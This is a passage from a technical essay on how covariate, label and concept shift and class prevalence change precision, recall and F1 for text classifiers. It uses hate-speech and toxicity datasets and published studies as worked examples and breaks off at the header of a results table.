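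P(y∣x) changes under label shift. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a cough, which is a weak sign of pneumonia in normal times and a stronger one during an epidemic, although the disease causes the same symptoms in both. In the table, the chance that a text with a slur is positive rises from 40% to 67%.

Because label shift leaves these quantities fixed, a change in one of them means that label shift can't be the only cause of a loss. The AI-text detector that Shen and colleagues trained on MIRAGE had an AUC of 0.976 on its own dataset and 0.605 on MAGE. A different share of machine-written texts could not have caused this drop by itself, so the texts within at least one of the two classes must have differed between the datasets.

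Under concept shift, the texts are the same, so the classifier gives them the same scores and flags the same number of them (200 in the example). Precision, recall and the false positive rate all change because the labels have changed. A platform that tracked only the share of posts flagged would not detect the shift.

A difference in prevalence is weak evidence of label shift. If 10% of one dataset and 25% of another are positive, the cause may be a different keyword search or a broader definition of hate speech, though many researchers describe such a difference as a change in class balance.

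### Real datasets mix the shifts

Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention cases where both factors change at once, such as P(x) together with P(y∣x). They say these cases are rarer than the pure ones and consider them impossible to solve. But mixed shifts are normal between text datasets built by different teams. A single team can keep its guidelines fixed while the incoming texts change, but a second team usually chooses its own platform, search terms, guidelines and annotators.

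The Waseem and Davidson datasets both consist of English tweets, but they differ in every factor: the mix of tweets, the annotators' categories, the prevalence of positive texts and the words typical of those texts. Measuring how much each difference contributes to the loss in performance between the two datasets requires experiments that vary one factor at a time.

### Selection bias

Many of these differences arise when a team decides which texts to keep. Statisticians describe this with a selection variable s, which is 1 if a text enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. If P(x, y) is the distribution in the whole population, such as all the posts on a platform, then the distribution in the dataset is

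P(x, y∣s = 1) = P(s = 1∣x, y) P(x, y) / P(s = 1)

The selection probability P(s = 1∣x, y) determines the kind of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish four cases, here with examples from text:

| Selection depends on | Possible result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text nor label | No shift | A random sample of posts |
| Text only | Covariate shift | A search for slurs before anyone labels the posts |
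| Label only | Label shift | Randomly dropping negative texts to balance the classes |
| Text and label | Any shift or mixture | Dropping the borderline negative texts |

In the slur example, a team would get the proportions in the covariate shift row by keeping every source text with a slur and one in six of the others. Keeping every positive source text and one in three of the negative ones would give the proportions in the label shift row.

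Selecting which examples to keep can cause concept shift even if no annotator changes a label. Shubeli and colleagues discarded the Davidson tweets that the majority had called offensive and nobody had called hate speech. Nearly all the offensive tweets that remained were labelled positive. A classifier trained on the remaining tweets could therefore learn that offensive language means hate speech, although the annotators had judged that most of the offensive tweets were not hate speech.

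Texts can also drop out after labelling, as nearly all the racist tweets in the Waseem dataset did. Their loss changed the prevalence of positive texts and what a typical one looked like.

If selection depends only on the text, a researcher can in principle correct for it by giving each text a weight of 1 / P(s = 1∣x). In the slur example, each text without a slur would count six times. But this works only if every kind of text had some chance of selection. The Davidson dataset contains only tweets with a term from the search list, so it has no other tweets to give more weight to. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this censorship.

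Shift can also have causes other than selection. Language changes over time, and spammers reword their messages to get past existing filters. Either change can affect any of the factors. Selection can explain the difference between two datasets only if the source is a biased sample of the target population, which requires every text that occurs in the source to be possible in the target. A collection of old novels does not meet that condition if the target is Reddit.

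### What unlabelled texts can and cannot reveal

Researchers often have plenty of texts from the target but no labels for them. Unlabelled texts are a sample from P(x) and contain no direct information about P(y∣x). Suppose two teams download the same posts and label them under different definitions. Before the labelling, their datasets are identical, so no statistical test could reveal which definition each team will apply, however many posts they download. When P(x) and P(y∣x) both differ, unlabelled texts can reveal only the difference in P(x).

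Lipton and colleagues note that correcting a classifier without target labels is impossible unless one assumes something about how the distribution changed. If the change is pure label shift, they can estimate the new prevalence π from the share of texts that a classifier flags:

share flagged = recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

With the recall and false positive rate from the source row of the slur example, this equation gives the right answer for the label shift row, where the classifier flags 30% of the texts and π is therefore 25%. It gives the wrong answer for the covariate shift and concept shift rows, where the true prevalence is also 25%. In the covariate shift row the classifier flags 60% of the texts, so the estimate is 70%. In the concept shift row it flags 20%, as it did in the source, so the estimate stays at 10%. A researcher could not tell from the unlabelled texts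 that the assumption was wrong.

### An upper limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a target dataset. It concerns the error rate, which is the share of wrong decisions, or 1 minus accuracy. For any classifier h from a given family,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) are the error rates on the source and target. The family is the set of classifiers that a training procedure can choose from, such as all logistic regressions with a particular list of words as features.

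The distance term ½ d(S, T) compares the texts without using their labels. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on source texts and how often they disagree on target texts. It is 0 if the two datasets have the same distribution of texts and can be as high as 1.

The joint error λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on the two datasets. If h* is the classifier that achieves it, then λ = εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*). λ is low if one classifier in the family can closely match the labels from both teams of annotators.

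The proof takes three steps. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of the source texts, and h* is wrong on 3% of the source texts and 4% of the target texts. The two classifiers can disagree about a source text only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 8% of the source texts. If the distance term is 0.20, they disagree on at most 28% of the target texts. Since h can be wrong about a target text only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, the error rate of h on the target is at most 32%. The formula gives the same result, 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.32. When researchers estimate the distance from samples of texts, they must add a term for chance error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

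Covariate shift mainly affects the distance term, and concept shift mainly affects λ. Label shift can affect both, because it changes the mix of texts as well as the probability that a given text is positive.

### When two teams would label the same text differently

Suppose two teams label the same texts and disagree on one text in five. A classifier gives each text one label, so on every disputed text it must be wrong according to at least one team. Its error rates against the two sets of labels therefore add up to at least 20%. A classifier that reproduces the source labels perfectly will have a 20% error rate against the target labels, while another might have a 10% error rate against each set. This minimum would remain even with more source texts, a better model or a method that adapts only the texts.

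For the relabelled tweets from Liartis and colleagues, any classifier's error rates against the old and new labels must add up to at least 0.34 in English, 0.43 in French and 0.28 in Greek. These minimums would probably be lower for an ordinary stream of posts.

The argument depends on the disputed texts occurring in both datasets. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where they do not. The source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. The target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The target team's rule would label half of the source inputs differently, but a classifier that labels everything between −½ and 1½ as positive makes no mistakes on either dataset. Likewise, if one team labelled only football posts and the other only gaming posts,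 a classifier could recognise the topic and apply that team's rule.

Removing the differences between the texts, as many adaptation methods aim to do, eliminates that possibility. These methods train a model to represent source and target texts so that another model cannot tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues move both sets of numbers in their example onto the range from 0 to 1, where the two distributions match perfectly. The source positives now fill the upper half and the target positives the lower half, so any classifier is wrong about each number in exactly one of the datasets. The distance term falls to 0, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

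Matching the texts is also a problem when the prevalence differs. If the source and target texts look identical to a classifier, it must flag the same share of both. In the Waseem and Davidson tweets that Swamy and colleagues used, the prevalence is 26% in one dataset and 77% in the other, so that share will be wrong for at least one of them, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.51. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result, which also covers texts that match imperfectly. In their experiments with images of digits, accuracy on the target rose during the first few training steps and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match the texts and minimise the source error are "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions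 differ.

### What the bound does not predict

In practice, the bound is usually far too high to serve as a forecast. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training classifiers on reviews of books, DVDs and other products to classify clothing reviews as positive or negative. They estimated the distance between each source and the clothing reviews by training a linear classifier to tell the two apart, treating sources that were easier to separate as more distant. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of a coin toss. The researchers say they had much too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. The distances were still useful for comparing sources, because classifiers trained on more distant sources made more errors on clothing reviews.

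In that experiment they left λ out, reasoning that praise and complaint use much the same words whatever the product. The relabelled tweets show that researchers can't assume the same of hate speech. They also can't check the assumption with unlabelled texts, because estimating λ requires target labels. As Ben-David and colleagues observe, anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

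Large neural networks make the distance term less informative. A more varied family of classifiers is more likely to contain a pair that disagrees on one dataset and agrees on the other. A family containing every possible classifier would include some that had memorised which texts belong to which dataset, so two datasets with no texts in common would be at the maximum distance, and the bound would allow an error rate of 100%.

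The bound also doesn't cover precision or recall. When positive texts are rare, a program that never flags anything would meet almost any limit on the error rate.

The bound also cannot explain why transfer often works better in one direction than in the other. The distance and λ stay the same when the source and target are swapped, so the bound adds the same amount to the source error in both directions. But Swamy and colleagues found that performance fell much less from Davidson to Founta than from Founta to Davidson.

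## How does the share of positive texts change precision and F1?

The share of positive texts varies widely between datasets, partly because of how teams collect texts and convert labels. Rahman and colleagues built a dataset without searching for hate words, and 14.12% of its tweets are hateful. The share is far lower on Twitter as a whole. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and found that 0.7% were hateful on average.

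Differences in the share of positive texts can change precision and F1 a great deal, even if the classifier flags the same share of positive texts and the same share of negative texts in every dataset.

### Precision and F1 as functions of prevalence

Suppose a dataset has N texts and a prevalence of π. It contains πN positive texts, and the classifier flags a share TPR of them (the true positive rate, or recall). It also contains (1 − π)N negative texts, and the classifier flags a share FPR of those (the false positive rate). Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged texts, and N cancels out:

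precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of positive texts:

F1 = 2π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR + π)

The table applies both formulas to a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. Each row is a dataset of 10,000 texts.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
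|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. The number of true positives for each false positive is

π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The first factor, the ratio of positive to negative texts, depends on the dataset and falls from 1 in the top row to 1/99 in the bottom row. The second, recall divided by the false positive rate, depends on the classifier and is 8 here. At a prevalence of 1%, the second factor would have to be 99 for half of the flagged texts to be positive. With a recall of 0.80, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.008.

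Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers has the higher F1, as Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. For example, a more cautious classifier with a recall of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.01 has an F1 of 0.66 at a prevalence of 50%, compared with 0.84 for the classifier in the table. At 10% the cautious classifier has the slightly higher F1, 0.63 compared with 0.59, and at 1% the gap widens to 0.40 compared with 0.14. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by choosing a prevalence at which their own method scores best.

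*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. At a prevalence of 1%, the single detector's precision is 0.57 and the ensemble's is 0.13, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. On a balanced test set, the same rates would give precisions of 0.99 and 0.94, a difference that would be easy to overlook.

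### A program that flags everything

A program that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A classifier that labels every text positive has an F1 of 0.02 when 1% of the texts are positive, 0.18 when 10% are, 0.67 when 50% are and 0.91 when 83% are.

The classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 would have an F1 of 0.88 on that last dataset, lower than the program's. It scores lower than the program at any prevalence above (TPR − FPR) / (1 − FPR), which is 78% for this classifier. A high F1 on a mostly positive dataset is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned anything. Macro-F1 reveals the problem, because the program's F1 for the negative class is 0, which brings the average of the two classes down to 0.45.

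Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier that has learned nothing maximizes its expected F1 by flagging every text. Such a classifier gives all n texts the same score, so it can only choose how many to flag. If it flags c texts, πc of them will be positive on average, where π is the share of positive texts, and its expected F1 is 2πc / (πn + c). This rises with c, so it is highest when the classifier flags all n texts.

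They also proved that if a classifier's scores are correct probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Such a classifier with a best possible F1 of 0.60 should flag every text with at least a 30% chance of being positive. Since the best possible F1 depends on prevalence, a threshold tuned for F1 on one dataset will usually be wrong for a dataset with a different prevalence.

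### One detector on three pools of candidates

The precision formula is simple, but people rarely check it against real data. Checking it requires running one detector in several places and finding out which of its detections are correct in each. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) does this for a task that doesn't involve text. Its detector scans the prices of futures on the S&P 500 share index for sudden moves, to find the times of official economic announcements. The researchers ran it on three pools of candidate dates and could check every detection, because the announcing institutions publish the real times.

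| Pool | Candidates | Prevalence | Detections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 1.000 |
| First Fridays (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6–16 (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 0.183 |

Precision in the third pool was 0.183. The formula gave 0.177, which is 3.3% too low. Assuming that precision stays the same across pools would have given 0.955, the average for the first two.

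A scaling mistake in the detector's code made it fire on about 36% of ordinary price windows. The pool of Federal Reserve meetings could not have revealed this mistake because it contains no negatives, so any detector would have a precision of 1 there.

The 3.3% error makes the formula look slightly more accurate than it would be in practice, because Huang and colleagues used the third pool's own recall. Recall was 0.90 in the first pool, 0.68 in the second and 0.66 in the third. Someone without labels for the third pool might have used the average of the first two, and the formula would then have given 0.20, which is still far closer to the true value than 0.955.

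### Restating scores at a common prevalence

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, use the same reasoning to compare scores from datasets with different prevalence. They choose a reference prevalence π₀ and multiply the false positives by a factor k, which gives the precision that the classifier would have at π₀:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + k FP), with k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

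Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Calibrated F1 is the harmonic mean of calibrated precision and ordinary recall, which needs no adjustment.

*Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) gives the counts for an example. In one test on 15,150 jihadist and 14,850 harmless tweets, its classifier had 12,725 true positives and 2,887 false positives. That is a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.83. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues built looks much worse, with a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of 0.51 on hate speech. But only 5.8% of their tweets are hateful, compared with 50.5% of the tweets in the jihadist test. Restating the jihadist result at a prevalence of 5.8% gives

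k = 0.505 × 0.942 / (0.058 × 0.495) = 16.6

calibrated precision = 12,725 / (12,725 + 16.6 × 2,887) = 0.21

calibrated F1 = 2 × 0.21 × 0.84 / (0.21 + 0.84) = 0.34

At the same prevalence, the Davidson classifier has the higher F1, so the jihadist classifier's apparent lead came from its balanced test set. This doesn't show that the Davidson classifier is better, because the two detect different things and the Davidson figures may be too high. According to the 2018 paper, a real stream of tweets probably contains thousands of harmless tweets for every hateful one. At a thousand to one, the calibrated precision would be 0.004.

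Siblini and colleagues advise against automatically setting π₀ to 50%. On four datasets where fewer than 1% of the examples were positive, they found that metrics calibrated to 50% ranked models more like AUC than like the original precision-based metrics. A developer preparing for deployment could instead set π₀ to the lowest prevalence they expect, to see the worst case. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a calibrated metric at prevalences of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, which avoids relying on a single guess.

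Calibrated F1 is also useful for comparing labels within one dataset. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used it to match features inside a language model with the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. Some tags are much rarer than others, so their ordinary F1 scores are not on the same scale. Calibration removes that difference, but in the researchers' simulations calibrated F1 still varied widely when there were few positive examples, and they excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts.

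Researchers can also match the prevalence by randomly dropping texts from one class. Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with the average over 1,000 such samples and got nearly the same results. A single sample is less reliable. Brabec and colleagues drew 30 random samples from a set of images, raising the prevalence from 0.1% to 1%. The precision at a given recall varied considerably between samples, although each had 5,000 images. They recommend keeping all the data and using the formula.

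Even then, converting precision to a low prevalence magnifies any error in the estimated false positive rate. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.60 and wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 negative texts. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.38. Another sample of 10,000 negatives might by chance have produced 5 or 15 false positives, which would give a precision of 0.55 or 0.29. A test set for a rare class therefore needs many negative texts as well as enough positive ones.

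### Which averages depend on prevalence

Researchers often choose macro-F1 to treat rare and common classes equally, but Opitz shows that it doesn't fully do so, because each class's F1 still depends on how common the other classes are. The table gives several summary scores for the classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. Macro recall and macro precision are unweighted averages over the two classes, while weighted F1 weights each class's F1 by its number of texts.

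| Score | Prevalence 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Macro precision | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

As positive texts become rarer, macro-F1 falls by 31 points while weighted F1 rises by 9, so two papers could report opposite trends for the same classifier. Only macro recall, which many researchers call balanced accuracy, stays the same.

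Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a neural network for each task and changed only the mix of classes in the test data, from balanced to as uneven as ten to one. F1 changed by up to 0.46, while balanced accuracy and AUC remained reliable.

A score that doesn't depend on prevalence can still be the wrong one to report. At a prevalence of 1%, the classifier in the table has a macro recall of 0.85, but over 90% of the texts it flags are harmless. A moderator who has to read the flagged texts needs to know the precision.

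### When recall and the false positive rate also change

All these conversions assume pure label shift. In the earlier slur example, prevalence rose to 25% under all three kinds of shift, so the formula gives a precision of 0.67 for each. That figure is correct only under label shift. The true precision was 0.40 under covariate shift and 0.75 under concept shift.

Recall and the false positive rate usually change along with prevalence between real datasets. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, tried to separate these effects for fake news classifiers. A linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 on familiar topics to 0.81 on new ones, which had a different share of fake articles. When Verma matched the prevalence by randomly dropping real articles, F1 rose to 0.94, so prevalence explains about 14 of the 18 points lost. It explains much less of the loss for DistilBERT, a smaller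 version of BERT, whose F1 was above 0.99 on familiar topics but only 0.69 on new ones, even after the same correction.

Verma also reports that the linear classifier's average precision fell by 5.2 points, and treats this as a genuine loss of ability to tell fake articles from real ones. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. It depends on prevalence because precision does, so the change in prevalence may also explain some of the drop.

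Average precision fell much further in the random samples of tweets. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available hate speech classifiers and found an average precision of 40% on existing academic datasets but only 9.4% on their own. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence. The results also differed between countries in ways that prevalence cannot explain. Hate speech was rarer in the Nigerian sample (0.3%) than in the American one (0.5%), yet the best classifier had an average precision of 30.9% on Nigerian tweets and 12.3% on American ones. The researchers suggest that the Nigerian classifier did well because its training data was labelled using partly the same definition and instructions as their own dataset. These comparisons are imprecise because each sample of 20,000 tweets contained only 31 to 430 hateful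 ones.

The random samples also contained a different mix of negative texts from a typical academic dataset. A false positive rate is an average over all kinds of negative text, so it can change even if the rate for each kind stays the same. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of offensive tweets and 1% of neutral ones. If a search for slurs produces a dataset where 80% of the negatives are offensive, the false positive rate is about 24%. If only 5% of the negatives in a random sample are offensive, the rate is about 2%. Using the first rate for the random sample would greatly overstate the number of false positives.

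Offensive tweets were still a serious problem in the random samples, where they were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones. On average, they made up about a third of the best classifier's 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

In some cases only one of the two rates changes. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested classifiers that detect prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. A DistilBERT classifier's recall fell to 0.435 on texts containing code, from nearly perfect on other kinds of text. A simpler word-based classifier kept its recall on legal texts but wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless ones. A law firm that put this classifier's original false positive rate into the formula would overestimate its precision, even if the firm knew exactly how common prompt injection was in its documents.

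## Why does precision rise while recall falls, or the reverse?

A change in prevalence alters precision but not recall, so it cannot by itself explain why a classifier trained on another dataset sometimes has higher recall and lower precision, or the reverse. To explain this, it helps to specify what is being compared.

### Two comparisons

Larochelle and Khoury (2020), in *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection*, trained the same type of neural network on each of eight datasets of abusive messages and tested every classifier on all eight. One dataset consists of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and another comes from Formspring, a question-and-answer site, and is labelled for bullying.

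| Classifier | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia | Formspring | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Formspring | Formspring | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Formspring | Wikipedia | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The Wikipedia classifier has lower precision and recall on Formspring than on Wikipedia. But compared with the classifier trained on Formspring, it has lower precision and much higher recall on Formspring. A reader who confuses these two comparisons will look for the wrong cause.

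Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, named the two comparisons. The source drop is how far a classifier's score falls below its own score on the dataset it was trained on, and the target drop is how far it falls below the score of a classifier trained on the target. Across more than 14,000 shifts on seven language tasks, a harder target was a common reason for large source drops. Calderon and colleagues calculated both drops for single scores such as F1, but the same calculation works for precision and recall separately. For the Wikipedia classifier on Formspring, the source drops are 0.30 in precision and 0.09 in recall, and the target drops are 0.32 and −0.27.

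Prevalence, the share of examples that are positive, can affect a comparison of precision only when the scores come from different test sets. If the test sets have the same class proportions as the training sets, 6% of the Formspring messages and 10% of the Wikipedia comments are positive. The Formspring classifier's precision is 0.53 on Formspring and 0.65 on Wikipedia. With its Formspring recall and false positive rate, its expected precision at 10% prevalence is 0.66, so the difference in prevalence would account for the whole rise.

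It cannot explain the gap between 0.21 and 0.53 on Formspring, where both classifiers label the same messages. The Wikipedia classifier flags about 24% of these messages, and the Formspring classifier flags between 6% and 7%.

### A broader or narrower positive class

Suppose 300 of 1,000 texts are offensive, and 100 of those 300 are also hateful. One classifier detects offensive texts perfectly, and another detects hateful texts perfectly. Each is scored against the labels for the other category.

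| Classifier | Labels | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Hateful | 300 | 100 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hateful | Offensive | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If one class lies wholly inside the other and each classifier makes no mistakes by its own definition, the broad classifier's precision on the narrow labels and the narrow classifier's recall on the broad labels both equal the size of the narrow class divided by the size of the broad one. F1 is also the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether precision or recall is low.

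In *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German* (2024), a classifier trained and tested on one English dataset had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.73 on hate speech. After a second dataset was added to the training data, precision on the same test set rose to 0.77 and recall fell to 0.43. These opposite changes cancelled out in the overall F1, which was 0.64 both times.

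Breadth can be varied without changing either the model or the texts. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba, sorts texts into safe, unsafe and "controversial", and the user decides how to treat the controversial ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for both choices on two sets of user prompts, here for the largest model:

| Controversial prompts count as | Aegis | OpenAIMod |
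|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Safe | 76.0 | 81.3 |

Counting them as unsafe can only add to the flagged prompts, so recall cannot fall. The 12-point loss on OpenAIMod must therefore come from lower precision, and the 15-point gain on Aegis from higher recall. The developers attribute the difference to the stricter safety policy behind Aegis. Apparently for the same reason, the ranking of other companies' classifiers also depends on the dataset. WildGuard scores higher than LlamaGuard 3 on Aegis (89.4 to 71.5) but lower on OpenAIMod (72.1 to 79.5).

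Large language models that haven't been trained on a dataset also differ in how broadly they apply its labels. *To Jev or Not?* tested two OpenAI models on HateXplain, a set of Twitter and Gab posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The test set has 594 hateful and 548 offensive posts, and only the hateful ones count as positive. GPT-5.6 Luna had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.49, while GPT-6 Sol had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.64. Luna's figures imply that it flagged about 1,140 posts, almost exactly the number of hateful and offensive posts combined. The published figures don't show whether these were the same posts, but in a separate test with all three labels, Sol called 42% of the offensive posts hateful. Both models had been given a definition of hate speech that distinguishes it from offensive language.

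The same study shows that narrowing a classifier can remove false positives but also lower recall. When asked directly whether comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter were hate speech, a small Qwen model labelled nearly all of them hateful, so its recall was 0.999. The study then used two separate questions, whether each comment was abusive and whether it targeted people for their identity, and counted a comment as hateful only if both answers were yes. This removed 1,255 false positives, 96% of which the model had classed as abusive but not as targeting identity. On a different dataset, requiring both answers cut another model's recall from 0.76 to 0.17.

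Some false positives are correct decisions under another policy. *Baszta* (2026), which compares safety classifiers for Polish, notes that Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 cover topics such as privacy and intellectual property that its own five categories leave out. A text flagged for one of these topics counts as an error in the comparison. The paper treats the number of such flags as an upper limit on the errors explained by broader coverage, because some of the flags may be wrong under any policy.

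Some researchers respond by reporting only recall. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) does this when it tests classifiers trained on general harmful speech on datasets that label only indirectly expressed hate as positive and open abuse as negative. The paper's rationale is that many false positives are expected, which makes recall more meaningful than F1. Recall shows whether a broad classifier covers the narrow class, but a program that flags everything would also have a recall of 1.

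### Scores that move past the threshold

Precision and recall can also move in opposite directions when both teams agree on every label. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for negative texts and 2 for positive texts, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The threshold is 1 and the prevalence is 20%. On a second dataset, a difference in the texts, such as length, lowers or raises every score by 0.5.

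| | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| All scores 0.5 lower | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

Lowering the scores has the same effect as raising the threshold to 1.5. The classifier flags fewer texts, and a larger share of those it flags are positive. The texts stay in the same order, so AUC does not change. F1 hardly changes, although the classifier now misses almost twice as many positive texts.

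The model behind this example is signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1940s and 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who label posts for a platform, with one normal distribution for harmless posts and another for posts that break the rules. The theory separates two quantities, for which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

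d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two distributions, and the criterion c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. In the example, d′ is 2 in every row, while c goes from 0 to 0.5 when the scores fall and to −0.5 when they rise. If the distributions are normal and equally wide, d′ also equals √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this relation to measure how well language models recognise AI-written text.

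One cause of such a shift is the share of positive texts in the training data. Suppose two classifiers are trained on the same kinds of positive and negative texts, but 50% of the first one's training texts are positive and only 10% of the second one's. If both learn correct probabilities for their own data, their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), will differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, for every text. A text that gets a probability of 0.5 from the first classifier gets 0.1 from the second. With both thresholds at 0.5, the first classifier will have higher recall and lower precision on any test set with these kinds of text. The same effect appeared in early experiments with Qwen3Guard, where doubling the share of safe examples in the training data led the model to call some borderline texts safe that it had previously called unsafe.

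Real scores don't always fit two normal distributions. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that this model gives wrong thresholds when the scores form three clusters. Hate speech data may well form three, one each for neutral, offensive and hateful posts. A small shift can then move most of the offensive posts across the threshold at once, and its effect on precision will be hard to distinguish from the effect of a broader definition of hate speech.

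### Positive texts of an unfamiliar kind

A classifier can also miss positive texts because its training data contained nothing like them, while still finding familiar ones. Suppose all 100 hateful posts in the source dataset contain slurs, and the classifier finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 20 of 900 harmless posts. In the target dataset, 60 of the 100 hateful posts contain slurs and 40 use coded language. The classifier finds 54 of the posts with slurs and 4 of the coded ones, and again flags 20 harmless posts. Its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.58 and its precision from 0.82 to 0.74.

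When a classifier is moved to another dataset, positives unlike those in its training data lower both precision and recall, but recall falls much further. Precision appears to rise as recall falls only when the classifier is compared with one trained on the target dataset. The target-trained classifier might find 80 of 100 hateful posts, including coded ones, but also produce 60 false positives because coded language resembles ordinary speech. Its precision would be 0.57 and its recall 0.80, so the classifier from the other dataset would have higher precision and lower recall by comparison.

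Signs of this appear even within one dataset. Davidson and colleagues read the hateful tweets that their classifier missed and concluded that it probably missed many of them because they contained none of the terms most strongly associated with hate speech.

A narrow definition could produce the same pattern, but *DefVerify* (2024) found a case that this does not explain. The study tests whether classifiers recognise the kinds of hate speech included in their dataset's definition. Classifiers trained on HateXplain mostly did not, and they missed hateful test sentences about as often whether or not the definition covered them, so they had apparently learned something narrower than the definition.

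Training on more varied texts can help a classifier find positives it would otherwise miss, but it usually lowers precision. *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020) found that classifiers trained on a few thousand hateful examples had low recall on other datasets. Adding machine-generated examples to the training data raised recall by 48% and lowered precision by 20% on a combination of the paper's datasets.

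### Eight datasets of bullying and abuse

The full results of Larochelle and Khoury show these mechanisms working together. They used an LSTM because it was faster to train than BERT. Besides Formspring and the Wikipedia toxicity comments, their datasets were the Davidson and Waseem tweets and four others. "Insults" is a Kaggle collection in which only insults to a participant in the conversation are positive. The Stormfront posts come from a white-supremacist forum and are positive if they deliberately attack a group. Civil Comments contains comments on news sites, and "Wikipedia attacks" is labelled for personal attacks and harassment.

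Each cell gives precision, then recall. The rows are training datasets and the columns are test datasets.

| | Davidson | Waseem | Formspring | Insults | Stormfront | Wikipedia toxicity | Civil Comments | Wikipedia attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
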